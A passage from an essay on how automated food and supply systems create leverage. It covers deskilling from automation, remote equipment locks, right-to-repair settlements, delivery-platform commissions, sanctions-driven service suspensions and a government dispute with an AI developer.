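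By the Austrian pork model's standard, if a chain with a 38 percent share shut down completely, districts where it had that average share would be critically short. Albert Heijn never came close to a complete shutdown, because some warehouses kept sending food, the shops sold what they had, and most of the warehouse stoppage was over in three days. The Dutch experience supports the suspicion that such models exaggerate the effects of short stoppages.

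It also suggests that if Albert Heijn itself had stopped deliveries to force a concession from the public or the government, the chain would have lost about 40 cents of profit for every euro of lost sales, while its customers went to Jumbo. The company would not have met two of the six conditions for leverage, because its customers had alternatives and it had at least as much to lose as they did. Even with more than a third of the national market, it would have been in much the same position as the farmer who asks twice the usual price for corn.

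Customers on a Scottish island with a single Co-op had no competing supermarket to walk to. Unless they took a ferry, the company's decision about where to send its limited stock determined what food they could buy that week. Their dependence is easy to overlook because Co-op used this power to help them and no conflict arose.

The French attack exposed a different weakness in competition. Six rival retail groups lost refrigeration on the same night because many of their shops used similar equipment. France has many thousands of food shops, so most people could still buy chilled food on Monday morning. The attack did not affect the warehouses or the ordering software.

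## How the ability to work without the machines is lost

Albert Heijn's staff could still send out food in October 2026, but without the ordering software they had to guess which shop needed what. The ability to work by hand can decline this far without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it while the machines work. People lose practice, and companies don't replace trained workers who leave. Companies also throw away the tools and paper procedures, or redesign the system so that people can no longer run it by hand. People may regain lost practice within weeks, but a company might have to rebuild a warehouse before people could work in it again.

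### Taking over at the worst moment

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how workers lose skills when machines take over control, mainly in factories that run continuous processes. The remaining workers watch the plant and step in when something goes wrong. An experienced worker can move the plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced worker who has spent years watching the controls may perform like a beginner. A failing plant also needs unusual actions, so the worker needs more skill than usual, despite having had less practice.

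Someone who suddenly takes over an automated plant also doesn't know what state it is in. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A supermarket planner who suddenly had to replace the ordering software would face a similar problem, with thousands of shops to learn about and lorries due to leave that night.

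Skill loss can stay hidden for a generation. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual workers, and that later workers could not be expected to have those skills. A company might therefore get through its first stoppage easily and fail badly in a similar one twenty years later. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their staff almost never have to step in.

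### Measured skill loss in medicine

Bainbridge's paper does not measure how fast skills fade. The best recent measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used the software in only some examinations, and the researchers looked only at those done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for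 the drop is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a modest decline.

The software may not have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, so the doctors may simply have been busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found only this one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

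A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
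|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's before and after results differed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software in other examinations, and that such a loss may disappear once the software is gone. This is only partly reassuring about food, because the "after" figures average each doctor's work over a long period, typically about 100 examinations or more. They could hide a poor first week, which may be the week that matters most in a food stoppage.

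These studies are weak evidence about food for other reasons too. The doctors still did every colonoscopy by hand, and the software only pointed out possible growths. In an automated warehouse, machines do the whole job, so staff may get no practice, and new staff may never have learned it. On the other hand, most people can learn to pick cases from a shelf in a day or two, while learning to spot a flat growth in a bowel takes years. Among food skills, planning is probably the most at risk, such as deciding how to divide a short supply of chicken among hundreds of shops. Nobody seems to have measured how fast planners lose these skills.

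Even a modest loss of the ability to work without the machines would shorten the time a city's food lasts. If lack of practice cut the supply people could maintain by hand from 50 to 40 percent of normal, a city with five days of normal consumption in stock, rationed to 70 percent of normal, would run out in less than 17 days instead of 25.

### When people stop overruling the software

People can also stop using judgement that they still have. A shop manager may begin by checking every order that the software suggests, find that it is usually right, and eventually approve them all. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this process for an AI that can only give advice. Reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes like this:

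next reliance = (1 − δ) × current reliance + η × (1 − current reliance)

Here η is how strongly the advice builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. Suppose η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05 per month. A manager who starts by following none of the advice follows more than half of it after nine months and eventually settles at about two thirds. If the software then stopped building reliance, reliance would take about 14 months to halve.

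Oberman proves, under certain assumptions, that relying more on the advisor never increases what people can guarantee themselves by their own choices, whatever it recommends, and can reduce it. The result concerns the worst possible advice, so it does not mean that following good advice leaves people worse off. The model also leaves out how unaided skills decay. A manager who approves every order for ten years may lose the habit of overruling the software and the knowledge needed to do it well.

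### Staff, paper and buildings

A fallback that needs a minimum number of trained people can fail suddenly. Suppose a warehouse has 40 employees who know how to run it by hand, needs 20 of them to do so, and trains nobody new. If 15 percent of those remaining leave each year, 21 are left after four years and 18 after five. The warehouse loses its fallback during the fifth year, even though no one decided to end it.

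Other losses are deliberate. Alzuhair argues that food companies treat manual procedures as a cost and gradually abandon them, and that they stop training staff for overrides they never expect to need. Shortages of workers in transport, warehousing and public health inspection also limit how quickly people could get food moving again. The argument is plausible, but Alzuhair gives no figures for how many companies have abandoned manual procedures. Asahi and Bakker Logistiek had not, since both could still process orders by hand.

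The ability to work without the machines is hardest to recover when the workplace has been redesigned around them. An older warehouse has aisles, shelf labels and a fixed place for each product, so a worker with a paper list can find the beans. Some automated warehouses stack bins in a dense block that robots reach from above, with no room for a person to walk. The software may also put each bin wherever there is space, so that only its database shows where the beans are. Retraining staff would not help much there, because they would still need a way to reach the bins and a recent copy of the database, or another building. Farms could face the same problem if manufacturers stopped putting seats and steering wheels in tractors.

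### Why a company may drop its fallback

A company can have good financial reasons to let its ability to work without the machines lapse. Suppose a fallback costs the company 8 million a year and would prevent all losses from a stoppage, which has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. A stoppage would cost the company 100 million and society as a whole 1 billion, including the company's loss. The fallback would therefore save the company an average of 5 million a year, which is less than it costs, even though it would save society an average of 50 million.

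| Millions per year | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a fallback | 5% × 100 = 5 | 5% × 1,000 = 50 |
| Cost of the fallback | 8 | 8 |
| Result of dropping it | Gains 3 | Loses 42 |

The company would keep the fallback only if the yearly chance of a stoppage were above 8 percent, but society would want it if the chance were above 0.8 percent. Even if the fallback prevented only half the losses, society would still lose 17 million a year without it, and the company would have even less reason to keep it.

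Managers may be more inclined to give up the ability to work without the machines than this calculation suggests. The 8 million cost appears in the accounts every year, but the benefit comes only during a stoppage, and a manager who stays for five years has a 77 percent chance of never seeing one.

The invented company's loss is realistic for a big chain, since it is close to the profit that Ahold Delhaize expected to lose from its 2026 stoppage. The billion lost by society is harder to justify. Because Albert Heijn's customers could shop elsewhere, the public may have lost less than the company did, in which case the company had enough reason of its own to prepare. The public's loss is likely to be much larger than the company's where rivals cannot fill in, for example because they share the failed software or because an island has only one shop.

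A retailer that buys its software from another company and has no fallback is, like the invented city, exposed to a higher price when its contract comes up for renewal. If the supplier could then raise the fee by more than 3 million a year, dropping the fallback would be a mistake even for the retailer. The supplier gains when its customers forget how to work without its software.

### Cuba after 1990

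Cuba tested on a national scale whether people can go back to older farming methods. Its tractor fleet grew from 9,000 in 1960 to 70,000 in 1990, according to *An Examination of Cuba's Non-Sugar Agricultural Sector (1959–1990)* by Portuondo Botta (2026). Most of its machinery and farm chemicals came from the Soviet bloc. When that trade collapsed, imports of pesticides and fertiliser fell by about 80 percent, and the petroleum available to farms fell by half, according to *The Greening of Cuba* by Rosset (1994).

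Many farms returned to oxen. Rosset visited a state farm whose manager had resisted the change until fuel, tractor parts and tyres ran out. None of the workers or agronomists had ever worked with oxen, so the farm hired old peasants from nearby villages to teach them how to hitch and plough with a team. The manager came to see advantages. Tractors got stuck in the mud for more than a month each year, but oxen could plough in the rain, so the farm harvested three crops a year instead of two. The farm could recover the skill because people who had it still lived nearby, which was partly luck thirty years after mechanisation began.

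Other crops did much worse. Average sugarcane yields fell from roughly 54 to 42 tonnes per hectare. *Success and Failures of Inward-Looking Development in Cuba (1990-2008)* (Botella-Rodríguez, 2014) reports a steeper fall of about a third. Some small farmers who had never used much fuel or fertiliser kept their yields up. One who rotated cane with food crops and pasture harvested about 72 tonnes per hectare.

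Some of the replacements depended on things that were also scarce. Cuba tried to keep up milk production without fertiliser by moving cattle between small paddocks. The scheme needed portable electric fences, which were in short supply and stopped working in power cuts, and it failed.

Cubans went hungry for years. Average food intake fell from 2,908 kilocalories a day to 1,863 in 1993, a drop of 36 percent, according to Botella-Rodríguez. By 1996 it had risen to 2,335, still a fifth below the old level. It was 3,280 in 2003–05, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. More than 50,000 people developed an eye disease linked to vitamin deficiency. Cubans lost an average of 5.5 kilograms over five years, according to the BMJ editorial *Weight changes and health in Cuba*, though some of that loss came from exercise, since the country had distributed more than a million bicycles.

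The 36 percent figure may be too high. *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* attributes almost identical figures to surveys in Havana and Cienfuegos, and cities suffered the worst shortages. The review *Economic Sanctions Affecting Household Food and Nutrition Security* lists a study that found the calories available per person fell by only 18 percent.

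Much of the hunger also came from the loss of imported food. By some estimates that Rosset cites, Cuba had imported 57 percent of its calories, and its food imports fell by more than half. That would have removed at least 28 percent of the country's calories even if its own farms had produced as much as before.

Sources disagree about how well those farms recovered. Monthly Review's *The Paradox of Cuban Agriculture* (2012) calls Cuba a success because food production per person grew by 4.2 percent a year from 1996 to 2005, the best rate in the region. But growth after a collapse can be misleading, since output that halves and then grows at that rate for ten years is still only three quarters of its old level. A report quoted in SourceWatch's *Special Period in Time of Peace* put farm output in 1994 at 54 percent below 1989, though that figure may include sugar grown for export. Import data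 in Botella-Rodríguez are more encouraging and imply that the food Cuba grew for its own consumption rose from about 2.4 million tonnes in 1989 to 3.0 million in 1997. But a tonne of vegetables has far fewer calories than a tonne of grain, so the diet improved less than the tonnage.

Oxen and old skills explain only part of the recovery. The government broke up the state farms in 1993 and let farmers sell surplus food at market prices from 1994. Its researchers had also been working on alternatives to imported chemicals since 1982. A country that had to reorganise its farms without such preparation might take longer to recover.

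Cuba also shows that hunger does not necessarily produce political concessions. The United States tightened its sanctions in 1992 and again in 1996, but Fidel Castro stayed in power until 2008. The government rationed food and kept control of the country, and enough food still arrived to prevent mass starvation.

In May 2026 Cuban farms that lacked fuel were again turning to draught animals, now including buffaloes and horses, according to CiberCuba's *Cuban agriculture goes back to oxen and windmills* (2026). Earlier experience with draught animals may make the change easier, but it has not prevented shortages. *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba* (February 2026) reports that food production and transport had fallen, partly because of fuel shortages.

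### Crop yields without industry

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how crop yields would change if the whole world lost its electricity and industry, for example after a solar storm or a nuclear war. They divided the world's farmland into small cells and fitted a statistical model of how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then recalculated the yields with reduced industrial inputs. In the first year, farmers would have enough stored diesel to run their machines, but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides. After that, all these stocks would be gone.

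| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The losses would be largest where farming is most industrial. North America would lose almost 48 percent once stocks were gone, and parts of central Europe up to 75 percent, while Africa would lose about 26 percent.

The model probably understates the damage. It leaves out improved seed varieties because there were no adequate global data on them. Its estimates for farming without machines are also based on places where people do it every day, so it in effect assumes that a farmer in Iowa who has never worked with an ox is as skilled as someone who has done so since childhood. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that one draught animal can work five hectares, so Quint Pottinger's 2,000 acres in Kentucky would need about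 160 trained cattle and people to drive them. Modern cattle are bred for meat and milk, and training that many would take years.

A lock-out of farm equipment would do much less harm than this, because farmers would still have fertiliser, electricity and fuel, and many could drive older tractors. The estimates are more useful as a limit on how far a fallback could go, since even a complete return to animal power would leave industrial countries with roughly half their present yields. Eating grain that now feeds livestock would make up part of the difference.

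### How fast people can relearn

The Norwegian doctors and the Cuban ploughmen are evidence that people can keep or recover skills. AI may also help to teach those skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI assistance later did better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors. In a warehouse, an AI system on a phone could read labels, draw up picking lists and talk new workers through hand work they had never done.

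Such help has to keep working when the main system stops, so it cannot depend on the same network, database or company. If the operator of the locked system also supplies the guide, the guide adds to the operator's leverage. Bainbridge also pointed out that people who follow a computer's instructions react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking through a problem. Guidance is therefore likely to work better for packing boxes than for handling a fault nobody has seen before.

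Relearning manual work weakens an operator's bargaining position only if people can do it before the food runs out. If a city has five days of stock, still receives 30 percent of its normal supply, and rations food to 70 percent of normal, its stock will last 12.5 days. If its warehouse staff can raise the supply to 70 percent within ten days, the stock never runs out, and the city can refuse a bad deal. If they need 20 days, the city will have to live on less than half its ration for about a week. Farms take longer, because a farmer who learns to plough with oxen in the spring has nothing to sell until the harvest.

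## Who can cut off supply: owners, equipment makers, governments and intruders

A city needs a fallback because someone might stop its automated food system, often someone other than the owner. Ownership is the legal right to use a machine and keep others from using it, while practical control is the ability to make it run or stop. When machines were purely mechanical and owners held the keys, owners usually had both. A modern combine harvester also needs software that the manufacturer licenses to the farmer, electronic parts that a technician has to pair with the machine, and often a mobile connection to the manufacturer's servers.

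An automated warehouse can depend on even more parties. Suppose a retailer owns the building, a robotics firm licenses the control software, a cloud company stores the database of bin locations, and a government has legal authority over the cloud company. Any of the four could stop the warehouse. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a stoppage that year would be almost 4 percent.

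Adding a party that can cut off supply can also raise the price. In the invented city with no fallback, the city and the operator split a gain of 80 evenly, and the city paid 60. If a cloud company could also stop the system and bargained for itself, Nash's rule would split the 80 evenly among the three. The city would keep about 27 instead of 40 and pay about 73 in total for the same food. The cloud company could get its full third only if the operator had no time to move its database to a rival.

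### Five ways to withhold

| Means | What the customer notices | Who can usually do it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote disabling | The machine will not start | Manufacturer, dealer or intruder | An unlocking command |
| Refused repairs or updates | A fault stays unfixed | Manufacturer or dealer | Access to the part or software tool |
| Suspended account | Staff cannot log in or reach their data | Software or cloud company | Restored access |
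| Changed price or ranking | Higher costs or fewer orders, while everything still works | Platform or software company | A change back |
| Legal order to a supplier | The supplier stops serving the customer | Government or court | A new order, or a court that overrules the old one |

All five can be reversed, but some are easier to notice than others. A shop manager knows within minutes that an account has stopped working, but a restaurant that slips down a delivery app's search results may never find out why its orders fell.

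Intruders mostly get these powers by using someone else's access. Someone who steals a dealer's password can do whatever the dealer could do remotely, so a thief may also be able to use each remote function that a manufacturer adds for its customers' convenience.

### The tractors taken from Melitopol

In spring 2022 Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took all the equipment from a farm machinery dealership and sent some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The thieves could not use it because someone had locked it remotely, according to *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) puts the loss at 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Satellite positioning showed that the equipment had reached the village of Zakhan Yurt.

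It is unclear who locked the machines. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the John Deere dealership, Agrotek. The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* notes that the reports do not name anyone. The whole story comes from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman. He told CNN that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to get around the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

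Whoever locked the machines wanted to make them useless to the thieves and is not known to have asked for anything in return for unlocking them. Few people would object to that, but the same command would presumably work on a tractor whose owner had paid for it and was in the middle of the harvest. Unlike the thieves, that owner has the protection of a contract and the courts.

### Trains that stopped after repairs

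A software lock can disable a machine without a remote command. The best-documented dispute over hidden locks concerns the Impuls, a regional train made by the Polish company Newag. Some of these trains would not run after maintenance at an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). SPS brought in the security research group Dragon Sector, and in 2023 the group said it had found deliberate locks in the trains' software.

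One lock disabled a train that had stood still for too many days, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). Trains stand still for longer in a workshop than in service, so this lock would disable trains under repair without anyone sending a signal. Another lock used satellite positioning to recognise independent workshops. The researchers also described a lock that stopped a train after a million kilometres, according to Rolling Stock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. They got the trains running again.

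If the researchers are right, the locks would have pushed railway companies to buy maintenance from Newag. Newag denies programming its trains this way. It accuses SPS and the researchers of unlawfully interfering with the software and argues that this could endanger passengers. It has sued them in Warsaw for more than 6.4 million złoty, over copyright and unfair competition, and in Gdańsk for more than 5.1 million, mainly over harm to its reputation. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers* gives the sums as $1.7 million and $1.36 million, and reports that Newag claims both that the researchers modified the software and that they did not.

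Both suits were still open in March 2026. SPS planned a counterclaim for the time the trains spent out of service, and Poland's competition authority and prosecutors took up the matter. No court has decided whether Newag installed the locks, but the evidence for the locks is fairly strong. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the researchers' analysis trustworthy, and other railway companies reported similar experiences after the first press coverage, according to the rail news site RAILTARGET.

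This kind of lock would also work on a machine with no internet connection. A farmer or warehouse owner who disconnected a machine to keep the manufacturer out would still be subject to any lock the manufacturer had installed at the factory.

### Deere's repair software

Only John Deere makes software that can perform every electronic repair on its equipment. According to the US competition regulator, the FTC, Deere gave the full version only to authorised dealers, so farmers had to pay a dealer for many repairs and wait for one to be free. The FTC and several states sued Deere in January 2025, alleging that this gave it an unlawful monopoly over repairs.

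On 8 July 2026, Deere settled a lawsuit by the FTC and states over its restrictions on equipment repair. It neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, according to *Deere settles lawsuit by FTC, states over equipment repair restrictions* (Stempel, 2026). For ten years, Deere has to give farmers and independent workshops the same repair resources its dealers have, including tools to clear fault codes, pair new electronic parts and restart a machine that has gone into "limp mode", a shutdown caused by a fault in its emissions system.

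The deadline for the remaining tools is 31 December 2026, according to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026). Deere must consider what farmers can afford when it sets the price, since farmers who can't afford the tools would remain as dependent as before. It must also tell dealers not to retaliate against farmers who use the tools. The order takes effect only when a judge signs it, and in late July the FTC's case page still listed the lawsuit as pending.

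Farmers had brought their own lawsuits in 2022, which Deere agreed in April 2026 to settle for $99 million, again with no finding of wrongdoing. An expert for the farmers estimated that they had overpaid by $190 million to $387.3 million (Neeley, 2026, *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M*). The settlement covers more than 200,000 farmers, so the average overcharge was at most about $125 to $255 per farmer per year. These figures leave out losses from waiting for repairs, which may be larger for a farmer whose combine stops while ripe corn is standing in the field.

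Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval and set a final hearing for 19 January 2027. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, objects that the compensation is too low.

Farmers may be slow to use their new freedom to repair their own equipment. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a *Wired* report that Deere's self-repair software had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch. Deere seemed to have trouble making customers aware of the software, and that version lacked some of the dealers' tools, so the low number is not good evidence that farmers are content to use dealers.

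### What delivery platforms charge restaurants

In everyday bargaining, companies with leverage often keep the service running and change only its price. Delivery platforms such as DoorDash and Uber Eats connect restaurants with customers and usually supply the courier. In 2021 DoorDash offered American restaurants three plans, with commissions of 15, 25 and 30 percent of each order. The more expensive plans covered a wider delivery area and made the restaurant more visible in the app.

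On a $30 order with ingredients and packaging that cost the restaurant $12, a platform charging 30 percent commission takes $9 and leaves $9 for wages, rent and profit. The restaurant may welcome the order if the customer would otherwise have eaten elsewhere. But if the customer used to order by telephone, the restaurant makes $9 less on the same meal. A restaurant that leaves the platform loses both kinds of customer, so the platform's bargaining power grows as more people get used to choosing dinner in the app.

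During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of American cities and several states capped these commissions, typically at 15 percent. In the example, such a cap would save the restaurant $4.50. Platforms got some of the money back from customers. In Chicago, DoorDash added a $1.50 fee to each order, which would recover a third of the lost commission.

Two studies found that customers bore part of the cost of commission caps, but their results for restaurants appear to differ. *Regulating Powerful Platforms* (Li and Wang, 2024) compared American cities with and without caps. In the capped cities, independent restaurants lost orders and revenue on the platform, while chain restaurants gained. Platforms there had raised delivery fees and become less likely to recommend independent restaurants. Large chains had often negotiated lower commissions already, so a cap made independents less profitable for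 the platform but changed little for the chains.

Sullivan's working paper *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market* estimates the caps' effect on profits using a model fitted to data on orders and fees. In the model, the caps made restaurants better off, but customers and platforms together lost more than the restaurants gained.

Both findings can be true, because a restaurant can sell less and still earn more. Under the cap, the $30 order leaves the restaurant $13.50 instead of $9, so its platform orders could fall by almost a third before the restaurant is worse off. The caps covered only the commission, so the platforms could still change the ranking.

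New York City made its cap on the fees that food delivery platforms charge restaurants permanent in 2021, and the platforms sued. In 2025 the city let them charge up to 20 percent more for optional services such as marketing. Restaurants can decline these services, but a restaurant may feel it has little choice if its competitors all pay to be more visible.

### When a government gives the order

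On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. Days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara. Staff lost access to email and the messaging program Teams, and the company said it could not reach its data even though its licences were fully paid, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

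Microsoft apparently suspended service to Nayara to comply with the EU sanctions, and is not known to have wanted anything from the company. Nayara said that Microsoft had acted only on its own interpretation of the sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). The EU has authority over Microsoft's large European business, though not over a refinery in India.

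Nayara sued, and the Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara withdrew its petition, which seems more accurate than Nayara's description of the outcome as a ruling in its favour. The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut Nayara off.

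Nayara's refinery, which can process 400,000 barrels a day, reduced its output. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Losing email for a few days seems to have done much less harm than losing ships. A supermarket chain that lost its ordering software would probably be worse off than Nayara, because it has to deliver fresh food every day.

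### Dependence between states

States used trade this way long before they could do it through software. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed the practice in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade makes a country richer and better supplied for war, which Hirschman called the supply effect. It also gives the country influence over partners who fear losing the trade. This influence effect is stronger when the partner gains more from the trade and would find replacing it slower and more painful.

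Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Ending that trade would have been a disaster for Bulgaria but only a nuisance for Germany. Germany often paid more than the world price for its neighbours' crops, which made other buyers less attractive and gave the exporters a reason to argue at home for good relations with Germany. Such influence can look like generosity for years, much as the operator in the invented city charges 30 at first when it could charge 60.

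Hirschman also devised a measure of how concentrated a country's trade is:

concentration = √(share₁² + share₂² + share₃² + …)

The shares are percentages, so a country with a single trading partner scores 100 and a country with four equal partners scores 50. Four supermarket chains of equal size would also score 50. If all four ordered their stock through the same software company, the score for software would be 100, and a competition authority that counted only the chains would miss that concentration.

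Supplying a country with food does not always give the supplier influence over it. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States blocked the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union bought more from Argentina and other exporters. Grain is easy to buy elsewhere because ships can carry it from any exporter with a surplus. President Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981 after American farmers had complained about lost sales. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

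Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that modern networks give some states a different kind of power. In many payment and data networks, most traffic passes through a few central hubs, because new users want to join where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Hirschman's measure would not reveal this power, because two countries may trade little with each other and still rely on the same hub.

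Their main example is SWIFT, a service based in Belgium that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In 2012 the EU made SWIFT disconnect many Iranian banks, which made it hard for Iran to get paid for its oil. SWIFT reconnected most of them in 2016, after Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme. The disconnection was only one of many sanctions, so it is uncertain how much it contributed to that agreement. But the disconnection did meet the condition that a supplier be able to restore what it withholds.

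The panopticon effect could also matter for food, because ordering software records how much stock each shop has left. The software's operator, or a government that could demand the data, would know on which day a stoppage would do the most harm. The city would have no comparable data on how long the operator could sustain a stoppage.

### The dispute over Anthropic

A government can also depend on a supplier. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from military systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using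 them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Anthropic challenged the decision, and a federal appeals court ruled against it by two votes to one on 25 September. The law covers the risk that someone might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law concerns hostile or deceptive acts and that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked.

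The law firm's analysis in the National Law Review goes further than the ruling. Nearly every software supplier can send out updates and cut off customers who don't pay, and the firm argues that either ability alone could now be enough for a software company to count as a risk.

A federal court in California had reached a different conclusion in August about a parallel designation, made under a narrower law that requires an "adversary". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim", set the designation aside, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

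Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a serious argument for the government's side, contending that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations when it keeps control over lawful uses of a product they depend on. Even a well-meaning supplier creates this uncertainty, because a commander cannot know in advance which requests the model will refuse. But this is a stronger reason to choose another supplier than to stop every defence contractor from using the product in its work for the Pentagon.

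The Pentagon acted against what a supplier could do, and neither ruling depended on Anthropic having cut anyone off. The Pentagon could do this because it is a very large customer that also writes the rules. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But the Pentagon also depended on Anthropic. It required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*, presumably because it could not replace the model at once.

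The law that the appeals court applied covers what the federal government and its contractors buy, so it wouldn't help a city that feared its supermarkets' software supplier. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because, since 2018, it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

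### Why suppliers seldom cut customers off

Suppliers of food systems almost never use these powers to cut off a paying customer, because they would lose the customer's money, frighten other customers and probably face a lawsuit.

An operator that threatens to cut off supply can lose more in future business than it gains from even a large concession. Suppose the operator in the invented city earns 10 a month and expects to keep the contract for five years, for a total of 600. It could threaten a stoppage to demand a concession worth 100, but the city might then leave as soon as it could.

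| When the city could leave | Profit the operator would lose | The demand pays if the chance of the city leaving is below |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 480 | 21% |
| After 3 years | 240 | 42% |
| After 5 years or never | 0 | Any chance |

Suppliers therefore have less reason for restraint as customers find it harder to leave, which is also when customers need that restraint most. The same happens when a supplier has little future profit to protect, either because it expects to go bankrupt or leave the market within a year, or because a new owner bought it for its political usefulness. In both cases, a long record of fair dealing is weak evidence of how the supplier will behave.

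A supplier's concern for its reputation protects customers only if other customers can see what it did. A stopped warehouse makes the news, but a slower repair or a lower ranking usually doesn't, and the supplier can blame a technical fault. Finding the locks reported in the Newag trains took outside researchers with unusual skills. A supplier may also refuse service to one small shop or farm that nobody else is watching.

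The supplier's interests may not decide whether supply continues. Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to keep serving Nayara, but the penalties for breaching sanctions can be much larger than the income from one customer. An intruder who cuts off supply does not lose that income.

The law seems to work better against sudden cut-offs than gradual pressure. Nayara got its services back two days after the court issued notice, which would be soon enough for a city with five days of food. Farmers sued Deere in 2022 over repair costs going back to 2018, and their final hearing is in January 2027. A supplier that wants to use its leverage and keep its customers would therefore do better to raise prices and delay repairs than to cut off service.

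## What people lose when food no longer depends on their work

Workers can also stop deliveries by refusing to drive, load or pick. This gives people with no legal control over a food system some power over those who run it, and sometimes over governments. They lose that power when machines can do the work without them.

### The British fuel blockade of 2000

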